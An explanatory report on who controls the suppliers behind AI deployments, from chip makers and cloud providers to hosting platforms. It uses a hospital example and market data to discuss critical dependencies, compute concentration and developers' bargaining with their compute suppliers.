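# Who controls the computing power and monitoring that AI deployments depend on

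## What makes a supplier critical to an AI deployment, and who are the parties?

An AI deployment is the use of an AI model in a product or organisation, for example to answer a bank's customers or draft a hospital's letters. Few organisations run one alone. The model usually comes from a specialist developer, another company owns the computers it runs on, and one or two more firms operate between those computers and the user. Any of these suppliers can fail, change its terms or withdraw, and some can also read the data that passes through their systems. How much this matters to the organisation using the model depends largely on how quickly it could replace the supplier.

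Doctors at a hypothetical hospital use an AI assistant to write discharge letters. The hospital's supply arrangement is ordinary.

### One request from end to end

A doctor asks an AI assistant to write a discharge letter for a patient. The assistant, made by a software firm, collects the relevant notes from the patient's record and adds standing instructions that the doctor never sees, about length and tone and perhaps about never suggesting a dose. It sends all this text, called the prompt, over the internet to a hosting platform. Hosting platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, are cloud services through which customers use models, often ones made by other companies.

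The platform checks the software firm's account and passes the prompt to a copy of the model. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, describes how that copy is made and held. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and decides the terms of its release, delivers its software to Amazon, which copies it into separate accounts. Only Amazon's Bedrock team operates these accounts, and the developer cannot enter them.

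The copy runs on chips in a data centre. Whoever rents out that processing capacity (compute) is the compute provider. The chips produce the letter piece by piece, and the text travels back through the platform and the software firm to the doctor, who corrects and signs it. Any party that handled the text may have kept a log, a stored record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions.

The chips the doctor relies on perform inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. The developer trained the model earlier, possibly in another company's data centre, by feeding it a very large quantity of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Losing inference capacity would stop the hospital's letters at once, while losing training capacity would prevent the developer from making its next model but wouldn't interrupt the letters.

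*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps some 9,700 organisations using public documents. It defines one organisation as upstream of another when the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. The receiving organisation is downstream. So the chip designer is far upstream of the hospital, and the patient, who had no part in producing the letter, is at the downstream end. A single line is a simplification, since a software firm might also send corrected letters back to the developer as training material.

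Two variations on the example change who depends on whom. The software firm could choose an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without the developer. It would then no longer need the hosting platform, and the developer could not take back the copy, but the firm would still have to find chips. Or the firm could turn its assistant into an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user of an agent sets the goal, while the AI picks the means, calls on tools or other AI systems, and acts on outside systems directly. An agent at the hospital might book the follow-up appointment and order the medicine itself. A faulty order may then reach the pharmacy before anyone checks it, unlike a faulty letter, which someone has to sign first.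 The agent also brings in new suppliers, such as whoever runs the booking system.

### Five roles, perhaps three companies

A deployer here means any organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations, including both the software firm and the hospital. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for firms like the software company and call the hospital the "user". They complain that the European Union's AI Act uses different terms. The Act calls their user the "deployer" and their developer the "provider".

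One company may also hold several roles. On Bedrock, Amazon is both the hosting platform and the compute provider. Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI as a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a typical chain in which a single provider appears three times: it supports another company's AI service, sells an AI service to a further cloud company, and hosts the finished application. The hospital would learn little of this from its paperwork. It may have signed one contract, with the software firm, and not know whether that firm depends on two other companies or four.

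### Three tests for a critical dependency

A dependency is critical when the deployment cannot replace the supplier before going without one becomes unsafe. This depends on whether a substitute exists, how long switching would take, and what the deployment would lose in the meantime. Those losses determine how quickly it must switch.

The first link to consider is the software firm's dependency on its hosting platform. If the model is Claude Fable 5.1, the firm could get the same model elsewhere. In August 2026 its developer, Anthropic, listed it as available on its own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Switching would require a new contract, some reprogramming and the hospital's consent to sending patient data somewhere new. If that took two weeks, the doctors could write their letters by hand in the meantime, which would be slow and unpopular but which the hospital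 could safely keep up for a month. The dependency is therefore not critical, provided that the other platforms have spare capacity.

The link to the developer is harder to replace, even though other developers sell models that can write a letter. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who can get redress when an AI supply chain causes harm, explains why products built around one model's peculiarities are hard to move to another. The firm may have to retrain and re-evaluate, adapt core parts of its application, rebuild its engineering routines and teach its staff again. A hospital must also check that the new model does not leave allergies out of the letters. If all this takes three months, the link is critical.

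These durations are assumptions. Hopkins and colleagues describe the work of switching without timing it, and a hospital that wanted real figures would have to rehearse the switch. Whether a supplier is critical also depends as much on the use as on the supplier. If the hospital relied on the same model, over the same platform, to warn nurses of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, its tolerance would fall from a month to perhaps an hour. Both links would then become critical unless the nurses could still do the check themselves.

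A substitute for one supplier may not fix a failure that began with another. The same study describes a hypothetical case in which a company updates the voice-to-text model that doctors use to dictate notes into patient records. The update works better overall but makes more mistakes with a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents speak them. Another company's sepsis model reads those records, and its warnings get worse. Several hospitals decline to renew their contracts with the sepsis company, which may never learn why its product failed. Switching to a rival sepsis model would not help a hospital if the rival reads the same flawed records.

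### Dependence as power

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$. He held that B's dependence grows with B's stake in what A controls and shrinks as B finds alternatives, taking into account what those alternatives cost. Because dependence runs both ways, Emerson treats power as a property of the relation between two parties, and one party's advantage is the difference between $P_{ab}$ and $P_{ba}$.

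The three tests are a practical version of his two variables. Losses measure the stake, while substitutes and switching time measure the alternatives. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI services. A large provider depends little on any one of its many customers, but a customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business, so the balance favours the provider. In the hospital example, the software firm would notice within minutes if it lost its platform, but the platform's operator might not notice losing the firm.

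### To see, to stop and to change

This kind of power shows up in negotiations over price and terms. A supplier may also have direct power to see what the running system does, stop it, or change it. Different companies can hold these direct powers, and the powers can pass from one company to another.

Access to customers' prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock passed from Anthropic to Amazon within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 customers could use the model only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* said that Amazon itself keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, and that Anthropic receives none of it. Amazon says it does this because the developer requires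 human review as a condition of access. Anthropic can therefore require review without conducting it. Most other models on the platform are not subject to this review, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the general rule as "zero operator access", meaning that Amazon's staff do not see customers' content.

The same settings can also stop a customer from using a model. If a customer has chosen to let nobody store its data and then calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. A hospital with a strict rule about patient records would lose access to the model unless it qualified for an exemption from Amazon and the developer. More broadly, Cobbe and colleagues found that providers reserve the right in their service agreements to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will.

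Several parties can change the system without telling each other. The developer can release a new version of the model. The software firm can rewrite its standing instructions, and so can any other company that adds its own. *Position is Power* (2025) studies the bias that such instructions introduce and how the layers combine to shape the final answer. It notes that each organisation sees only the instructions it contributed. The voice-to-text update similarly reached the sepsis company's product without that company's knowledge.

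The table below shows roughly who holds each power for the discharge letters, with Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock under the terms of November 2026. The last row assumes a hosting platform that rents its machines from a separate company, which Amazon does not need to do.

| Party | See | Stop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own doctors' requests and letters | Yes, for itself | Little beyond settings and working habits |
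| Software firm | Whatever passes through its product | Yes, for all its customers | Instructions, tools, choice of model |
| Hosting platform | Stored prompts and outputs | Yes, by customer or by model | Which models and versions it offers |
| Developer | No prompts or outputs | Through its contract with the platform | The model itself, in new versions |
| Compute provider | The load on its machines; text only if the set-up allows | Yes, for everything on its machines | Very little |

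A doctor may be the first to notice that the letters have begun to leave out allergies, but the hospital can do little about it except stop using the assistant. The developer could correct the model, but on this route it doesn't see the letters and has to wait for a complaint to pass through two other companies.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party to such a chain cannot see. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with in turn. Further along, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. The hospital knows the software firm and can probably learn which model the firm uses, but it is less likely to know whose chips produced the letter. In the other direction, the developer knows the platform but may never have heard of the hospital.

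Even when a party knows which companies it depends on or supplies, it lacks information about them. The developer cannot foresee how customers will use its model, and customers cannot inspect how the developer trained and tested it. Many AI laws and policies rely on risk assessment, which the three authors argue requires knowing both how a system was developed and the setting in which it is used. They conclude that in many chains nobody knows both. They reason from how these services operate and did not measure how much real companies know about their supply chains. Three years later, Reed and colleagues reach a similar view of agents, and add that some risks arise only from the interaction of several suppliers' technology, so the hospital could miss them even if every company reported honestly on its own part.

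Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could push back the horizon by checking who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do, and by monitoring for misuse, though they expect such monitoring to reach only one or two steps along the supply chain. Another way is to have fewer companies. A single firm that supplied the dictation software, the records system and the sepsis model would know about every update to all of them, and Hopkins and colleagues think repairs could then be easier. But they also expect such a firm to fix what suits its own business first, and to have little reason to admit to the hospital that the fault was its own.

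## Who controls the computing power?

The platform that answers the hospital's requests depends on the companies that make, own and power its chips. A few firms dominate most layers of this business, though the leaders differ from layer to layer. Some firms work at several layers, so a developer may rent chips from a competitor or from one of its own shareholders.

### From the chip-making machine to the rented chip

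The most advanced chips are made with photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon using light. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes the Dutch company ASML as the only producer of the machines these chips require, Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer of the chips, and the US company Nvidia as the leading designer. This account comes from a 2022 history of the industry, so it describes the market before most of the AI boom.

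No other company could replace ASML at short notice, because none makes an equivalent machine. TSMC has rivals, chiefly Samsung and Intel, but a chip designer that switched to one would have to adapt its design to a different manufacturing process, test the result and find a factory with spare capacity. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If one stopped production, the other two could replace its output only as fast as they could expand their own.

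Chip design has more competition. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design alternatives. Google now sells its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), to other companies' data centres. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) mentions supply agreements through Oracle and Crux AI. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), TPU sales contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter. A developer can therefore switch from Nvidia to another supplier, although its engineers would have to rework software they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

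The chips then need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the consumption of 1.5 million American homes. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI compute (neoclouds), had 850 megawatts of active data centres. A world ranking matters less here than at the other layers, because a power station in one country does not help a data centre in another. Cen and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran temporary turbines in Mississippi and has agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove them all by July 2027. Epoch AI estimates that even when the building is ready, chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation.

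Cloud companies rent out the finished capacity. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives market shares from the analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave 2% each. The top three together had 61%, down from 63% a year earlier, when their share had been growing slowly for two years (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Newcomers have so far reversed only a little of that growth. These are shares of spending on all cloud infrastructure services, of which AI services make up about a third, so they are only a loose guide to who rents out AI chips.

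The times in the table below are rough judgements from the steps a switch would involve. None is a measurement.

| Layer | Leading firms | Time to a substitute | When the hospital would notice a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML | Many years | Perhaps never directly |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | A year or more for each design | When its suppliers need more chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months to years, depending on spare capacity | When its suppliers need more chips |
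| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Months for the software, perhaps longer for deliveries | When its suppliers need more chips |
| Data centre and power | Differs by site | Minutes with a standby site, a year or more without | At once |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Weeks, if another provider has room | At once |

A hospital would mostly be slowest to notice the failure of the suppliers that take longest to replace. If TSMC stopped work tomorrow, hospitals could still use the chips already in data centres to write discharge letters. A developer that planned to triple its capacity within a year, as OpenAI did in both 2024 and 2025, would be in trouble much sooner. TSMC is critical to that developer's growth, while a hospital that relies on AI to warn its nurses of sepsis depends critically on the data centre.

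### Who owns the installed chips

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, the most powerful chip for training common AI models in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported a world total above 15 million. Those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

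Five companies, which Epoch AI names as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that about three quarters of Google's holding is its own TPUs. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Google is therefore the least exposed of the five to Nvidia's prices and delivery schedule, though it still needs another company to manufacture its chips.

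The rise from 63% to 71% is compatible with the recent dip in the big three's share of cloud spending. Meta owns a great many chips but has no cloud business, and Google and Microsoft keep some of theirs for their own products. The ownership figures also stop at the end of 2025, before SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten.

Much of the remaining 29% belongs to neoclouds and Chinese companies. Another part belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them and states own few.

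All these numbers are estimates, because Epoch AI infers ownership from chip makers' accounts, company statements and analysts' reports. Its comparison of chip types leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. "Owner" is also a loose term, because outside investors hold part of some of xAI's data centres, and a company may have pledged its chips as collateral for a loan.

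### Owners and renters

Some of the best-known developers own hardly any of the machines they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals, of the compute that five of them had available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Mainly those of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
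| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | Presumably mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | Mainly those of Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Presumably mostly its parent company's, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | Mostly its own |

OpenAI, the largest user on these figures, rents its computing power, while SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, owns most of what it uses. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and other uses such as advertising or search. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

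Companies that own computing power also rent it from others. Meta has cloud contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, then rents it to its own customers. The hospital's software firm could therefore be paying Microsoft for machines that belong to a company it has never dealt with.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two fifths of the world total in January 2026. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories for now, but expects that these laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years. They could then no longer grow by taking capacity from other users, and their growth would depend on how quickly new chips are made.

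The AI developers that rent computing power mostly still only plan to build their own. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to invest in their own compute, and Anthropic intended to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Cen and colleagues list OpenAI as a partner in Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in the Emirates, and record that Mistral, a smaller French developer, borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to finance a data centre. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still described OpenAI and Anthropic as owning very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's 2% share of the cloud market is weaker evidence of building than it looks, because Synergy counts sales of cloud services, which a company can provide from rented machines.

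Buying chips wouldn't make Anthropic independent of its suppliers. Google designs TPUs, so Anthropic would still depend on Google if it bought them instead of renting them.

### Supplier, investor, landlord and rival

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Its AI arm, now called SpaceXAI, trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. SpaceX built data centres quickly and then began renting some of their capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Synergy now ranks it as the sixth-largest seller of cloud infrastructure services.

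An ordinary landlord would simply want Anthropic to prosper and pay its rent. SpaceX also gains if customers leave Claude for Grok. Anthropic is in a similar position with Google, which makes a rival model, rents it chips and owns part of it. In the records that Cen and colleagues collected, Anthropic and Google appear together in 44 of 48 months, with an investment in 40 of them and a supply relationship in 34. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48. (The rents, contract lengths and scarcity that decide who benefits from these ties are a matter of bargaining power.)

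Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company in this section and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is also buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that the deal is due to close in the first half of 2027. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. The site had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models when Nvidia announced the purchase, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

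Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face matters to anyone who chose an open-weight model to depend on fewer companies. Nvidia can't control copies that users have already downloaded, but it could influence which models visitors see first or how well the site's tools work with competing chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to models, clouds and computing platforms from across the industry, and that users will not need Nvidia's chips.

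Antitrust officials at the US Justice Department have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026. A longer investigation covers Nvidia's sales practices. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If that happened, Nvidia would have used its strength in one layer to gain ground in another. The department hasn't accused Nvidia of anything, and such inquiries often end without a lawsuit.

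### The industry as a network

Cen and colleagues looked for such ties across the industry. They began with 36 makers of large models and searched Google month by month for news of each one's partnerships, investments and acquisitions. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. The team then ran a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, over every document twice to extract pairs of related organisations, with the type and direction of each relationship. They tried to check 50 of these pairs by hand. They found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four, in some cases because the web page had disappeared.

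The analysis covers 4,520 of the roughly 9,700 organisations on the map, with some 37,500 ties between them. It excludes organisations that appeared fewer than three times.

Google has the most established ties, 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia leads when the count is of organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817. These rankings depend a good deal on where the search began. The fifteen best-connected organisations all come from the original list of 36, including Snowflake, a data company that ranks eighth, ahead of every chip manufacturer. The researchers warn that coverage is densest around large model makers.

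The ranking of organisations from upstream to downstream is less open to that objection. It uses SpringRank, a method that places suppliers above their customers as far as possible, even where supply relationships form a loop. TSMC ranks first, followed by Groq, the data-centre and cloud companies Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, and the chip designer Broadcom. None of the six was on the starting list. Large buyers such as American federal agencies and Uber rank near the bottom.

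Compute is more concentrated than models or data, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's share, $\sum s_i^2$, and one divided by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same result. That number is about 18 for chips and compute, in a network of 740 companies, compared with 28 out of 1,204 for models and 38 out of 559 for data. The shares are based on the number of relationships, not their monetary value, so a huge chip order counts the same as a small one. The researchers expect that revenue figures would show still more concentration.

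They also conclude that concentration is rising, which their measures only partly support. The share of ties that the top tenth of companies hold has grown, and so has the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But the number of equally large companies has also trended upward, which indicates less concentration.

To find chokepoints, the researchers first use an algorithm to sort organisations into communities with many internal ties. They then count how many neighbours each organisation has in other communities. In the compute network, Nvidia has 165 and AMD, in second place, has 48. The researchers infer that the whole network would suffer if an organisation with a high count failed, which is plausible for Nvidia. But the count can mislead about which organisations are irreplaceable. TSMC ranks eighth, one place behind OpenAI, and ASML is not in the top ten although nobody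 else builds its machines. ASML also appears in the data as an investor, having led a funding round for Mistral in 2025 and taken a stake of about 11%.

The data come from public, mostly English-language documents, so private deals are missing and press releases may flatter the companies that wrote them. For four fifths of the monthly ties, the only evidence is a single document. A hospital could use the map to find out which companies its software firm probably depends on, but it would seldom learn how large a supply arrangement is or how easily either side could end it.

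### Where the machines are

Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a government can enforce its rules more easily on machines inside its borders than on machines abroad. In October 2023, they took a census of where six large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) have their machines. Customers of these companies choose a "region", a cluster of data centres near a particular city. The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. China had 27 of the GPU regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world.

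The newest chips, H100s, were in far fewer places. Nine regions offered them, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Fifteen countries besides the United States and China had the A100, released in 2020, and thirteen had only the V100, released in 2017. The paper calls countries whose chips suit training "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models "Compute South". Countries with no public cloud AI compute, the large majority, are "Compute Deserts".

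American export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries also had older chips. One proposed explanation is that new chips reach the United States first because Nvidia's distribution is strongest there, and that early demand attracted investment that sustained the advantage.

The census counts regions but not the chips in them, a number the providers treat as highly confidential. It also leaves out Google's TPUs. Three years on, the hardware has changed. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and a newer chip, the B300, brought in most of it. A recent spending figure is consistent with the census. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian trade report on Synergy's data, puts the United States' share of the world cloud market at 44% in the third quarter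 of 2026.

Location can make a replaceable supplier critical. If the law required the hospital to keep patient records in its own country, only providers with suitable chips there would count as substitutes. Based on the 2023 figures, a hospital in Peru would have found one region with GPUs among the six providers, and a hospital in Norway would have found none. All six providers are American or Chinese, so a hospital outside the United States and China would have depended on a foreign company even if it had found a region in its own country.

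## Who has the stronger hand, AI developers or their compute suppliers?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies that have also invested in them. Several of these suppliers also sell the developers' models and build competing ones. Which side gets better terms depends largely on what each could do without the other.

### The deals of 2023 and 2024

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The evidence the companies supplied goes up to September 2024, and because the staff had to protect trade secrets, they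 often don't say which company a finding concerns.

Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google invested $2.55 billion in it. In return, the developers promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' clouds. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One of the cloud companies noted internally that it was not risking much, since it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

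The investors also held shares in the developers or rights to their profits (reportedly up to $92 billion in Microsoft's case), and staff confirmed that more than one partnership included a share of revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. At least one cloud company had a right to be consulted, and at least one had advance notice of important decisions.

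Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Other contracts required equal treatment instead of exclusivity. At least one obliged the developer to keep the models on its partner's platform on par with those it sold directly, so it couldn't release a new model on its own service first. That clause would benefit a hospital whose software firm bought models through the platform, but it removes the developer's best way to draw customers to its own service.

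The cloud companies learned a great deal about the AI developers they partnered with. One received weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. Several had access to the models' underlying technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The developers got engineering help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts, some much larger than those advertised.

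FTC staff also listed possible harms, though they did not claim that anyone had broken the law. A cloud company might keep scarce capacity for its partner, lock the partner in with contracts and specialised hardware, or use what it had learned to build a rival product. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson, supported the report's account of the deals but dissented from the whole section on their possible effects. She also shared concerns that Ferguson had set out in his own statement. She still thought the evidence "leaves no doubt" that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI markets.

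### What has changed since

OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone but now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle is also a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

An AI developer may depend on some suppliers more than others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, discusses OpenAI accounts in which Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue (roughly what it costs to serve customers) and close to half of a $34 billion total. Moving such work takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

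Outsiders know less about OpenAI's contracts than about Anthropic's, so they cannot yet compare the two developers' exit rights clause by clause. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale will not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Microsoft has also diversified its AI investments. In November 2025, it promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

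Anthropic's minimum-spend commitments to its older partners have grown from $4 billion to $110 billion for Amazon and from $3 billion to $121.3 billion for Google. The Google partnership reached a turning point in October 2025, when Anthropic secured access to up to a million TPUs. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025) valued that deal at tens of billions of dollars but still described Amazon as the more deeply embedded partner. Six months later, Anthropic still described Amazon's cloud as its main provider for training and for its most critical work. But Anthropic has now promised Google a larger minimum, over a shorter period.

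### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the sale, it published a prospectus, in which it described its business, contracts and risks to investors. The first public version appeared on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it three times in the following weeks.

The table combines several accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, covers the terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as amended on 2 November. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* gives the newer Microsoft figure and the terms with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, from the 10 November amendment. The SpaceX terms are in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

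| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027; SpaceX can do the same |
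| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can now end $34.9 billion of it, because a site lease was not in place by the deadline |

Google and Amazon have what the contracts call a true-up. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays them the difference.

Most of the amounts have risen since September, when Reuters saw a confidential draft. The minimum for Google rose from $111.1 billion in that draft to $114.5 billion in the first public version. Microsoft's rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and then again in November. Anthropic's total commitments were about $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, describing the filing as of 2 November, adds that the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments with no fixed amount. These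 sums mix guaranteed payments with maximum amounts, so they overstate what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. About 80% of the $518 billion total for six partners in the September draft was non-cancellable or due regardless of use.

Anthropic has enough cash to cover what it owes over the next year, so it does not have to accept the first offer of computing capacity it gets. At the end of September, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $69.8 billion was due over the following twelve months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that by the middle of the year the company still had most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. The share sale brought in about $81.3 billion, though part of that would have gone to existing shareholders.

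The SpaceX contracts are unusual in that either side can end them at short notice. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or some $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. Sean spreads the three clouds' minimums evenly over their terms and gets about $34 billion a year combined. Anthropic may well spend more than those minimums, so SpaceX isn't necessarily its biggest supplier, but a very large part of its computing power will soon depend on the SpaceX contracts.

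The no-cancellation periods in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027. If either side gave 90 days' notice on the first possible day, the contracts would end in late April and late June. That might be enough time to move to another provider with idle machines, but it is far too little to build a data centre. Unless another provider has spare capacity, Anthropic will depend critically on SpaceX, and it agreed to this knowingly.

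### Splitting the gain from a deal

A simplified negotiation shows what such terms are worth. Suppose a block of capacity is worth 100 to a developer, and the provider could rent the same machines to somebody else for 60. If the talks fail, the developer's alternative, perhaps older chips or a delayed model, is worth 10 to it after costs. The 60 and the 10 are the two sides' outside options, the best each can get without a deal.

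A deal raises the combined total for the developer and the provider from 70 to 100, a gain of 30. Any price from 60 to 90 leaves neither side worse off. If they split the gain equally, each ends up 15 better off than its outside option. The price is then 75, which is the provider's 60 plus 15, and the developer keeps 25.

Let $V$ be the value to the developer, $r$ the rent the provider could get elsewhere and $a$ the developer's alternative. The price $p$ is then

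$$p = r + \frac{V - r - a}{2} = \frac{V + r - a}{2}$$

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. The equal split is an assumption, and a developer about to run out of capacity might settle for less than half. Even if the split is unequal, an improvement in either side's outside option moves the price in that side's favour. With an equal split, the price moves by half the improvement.

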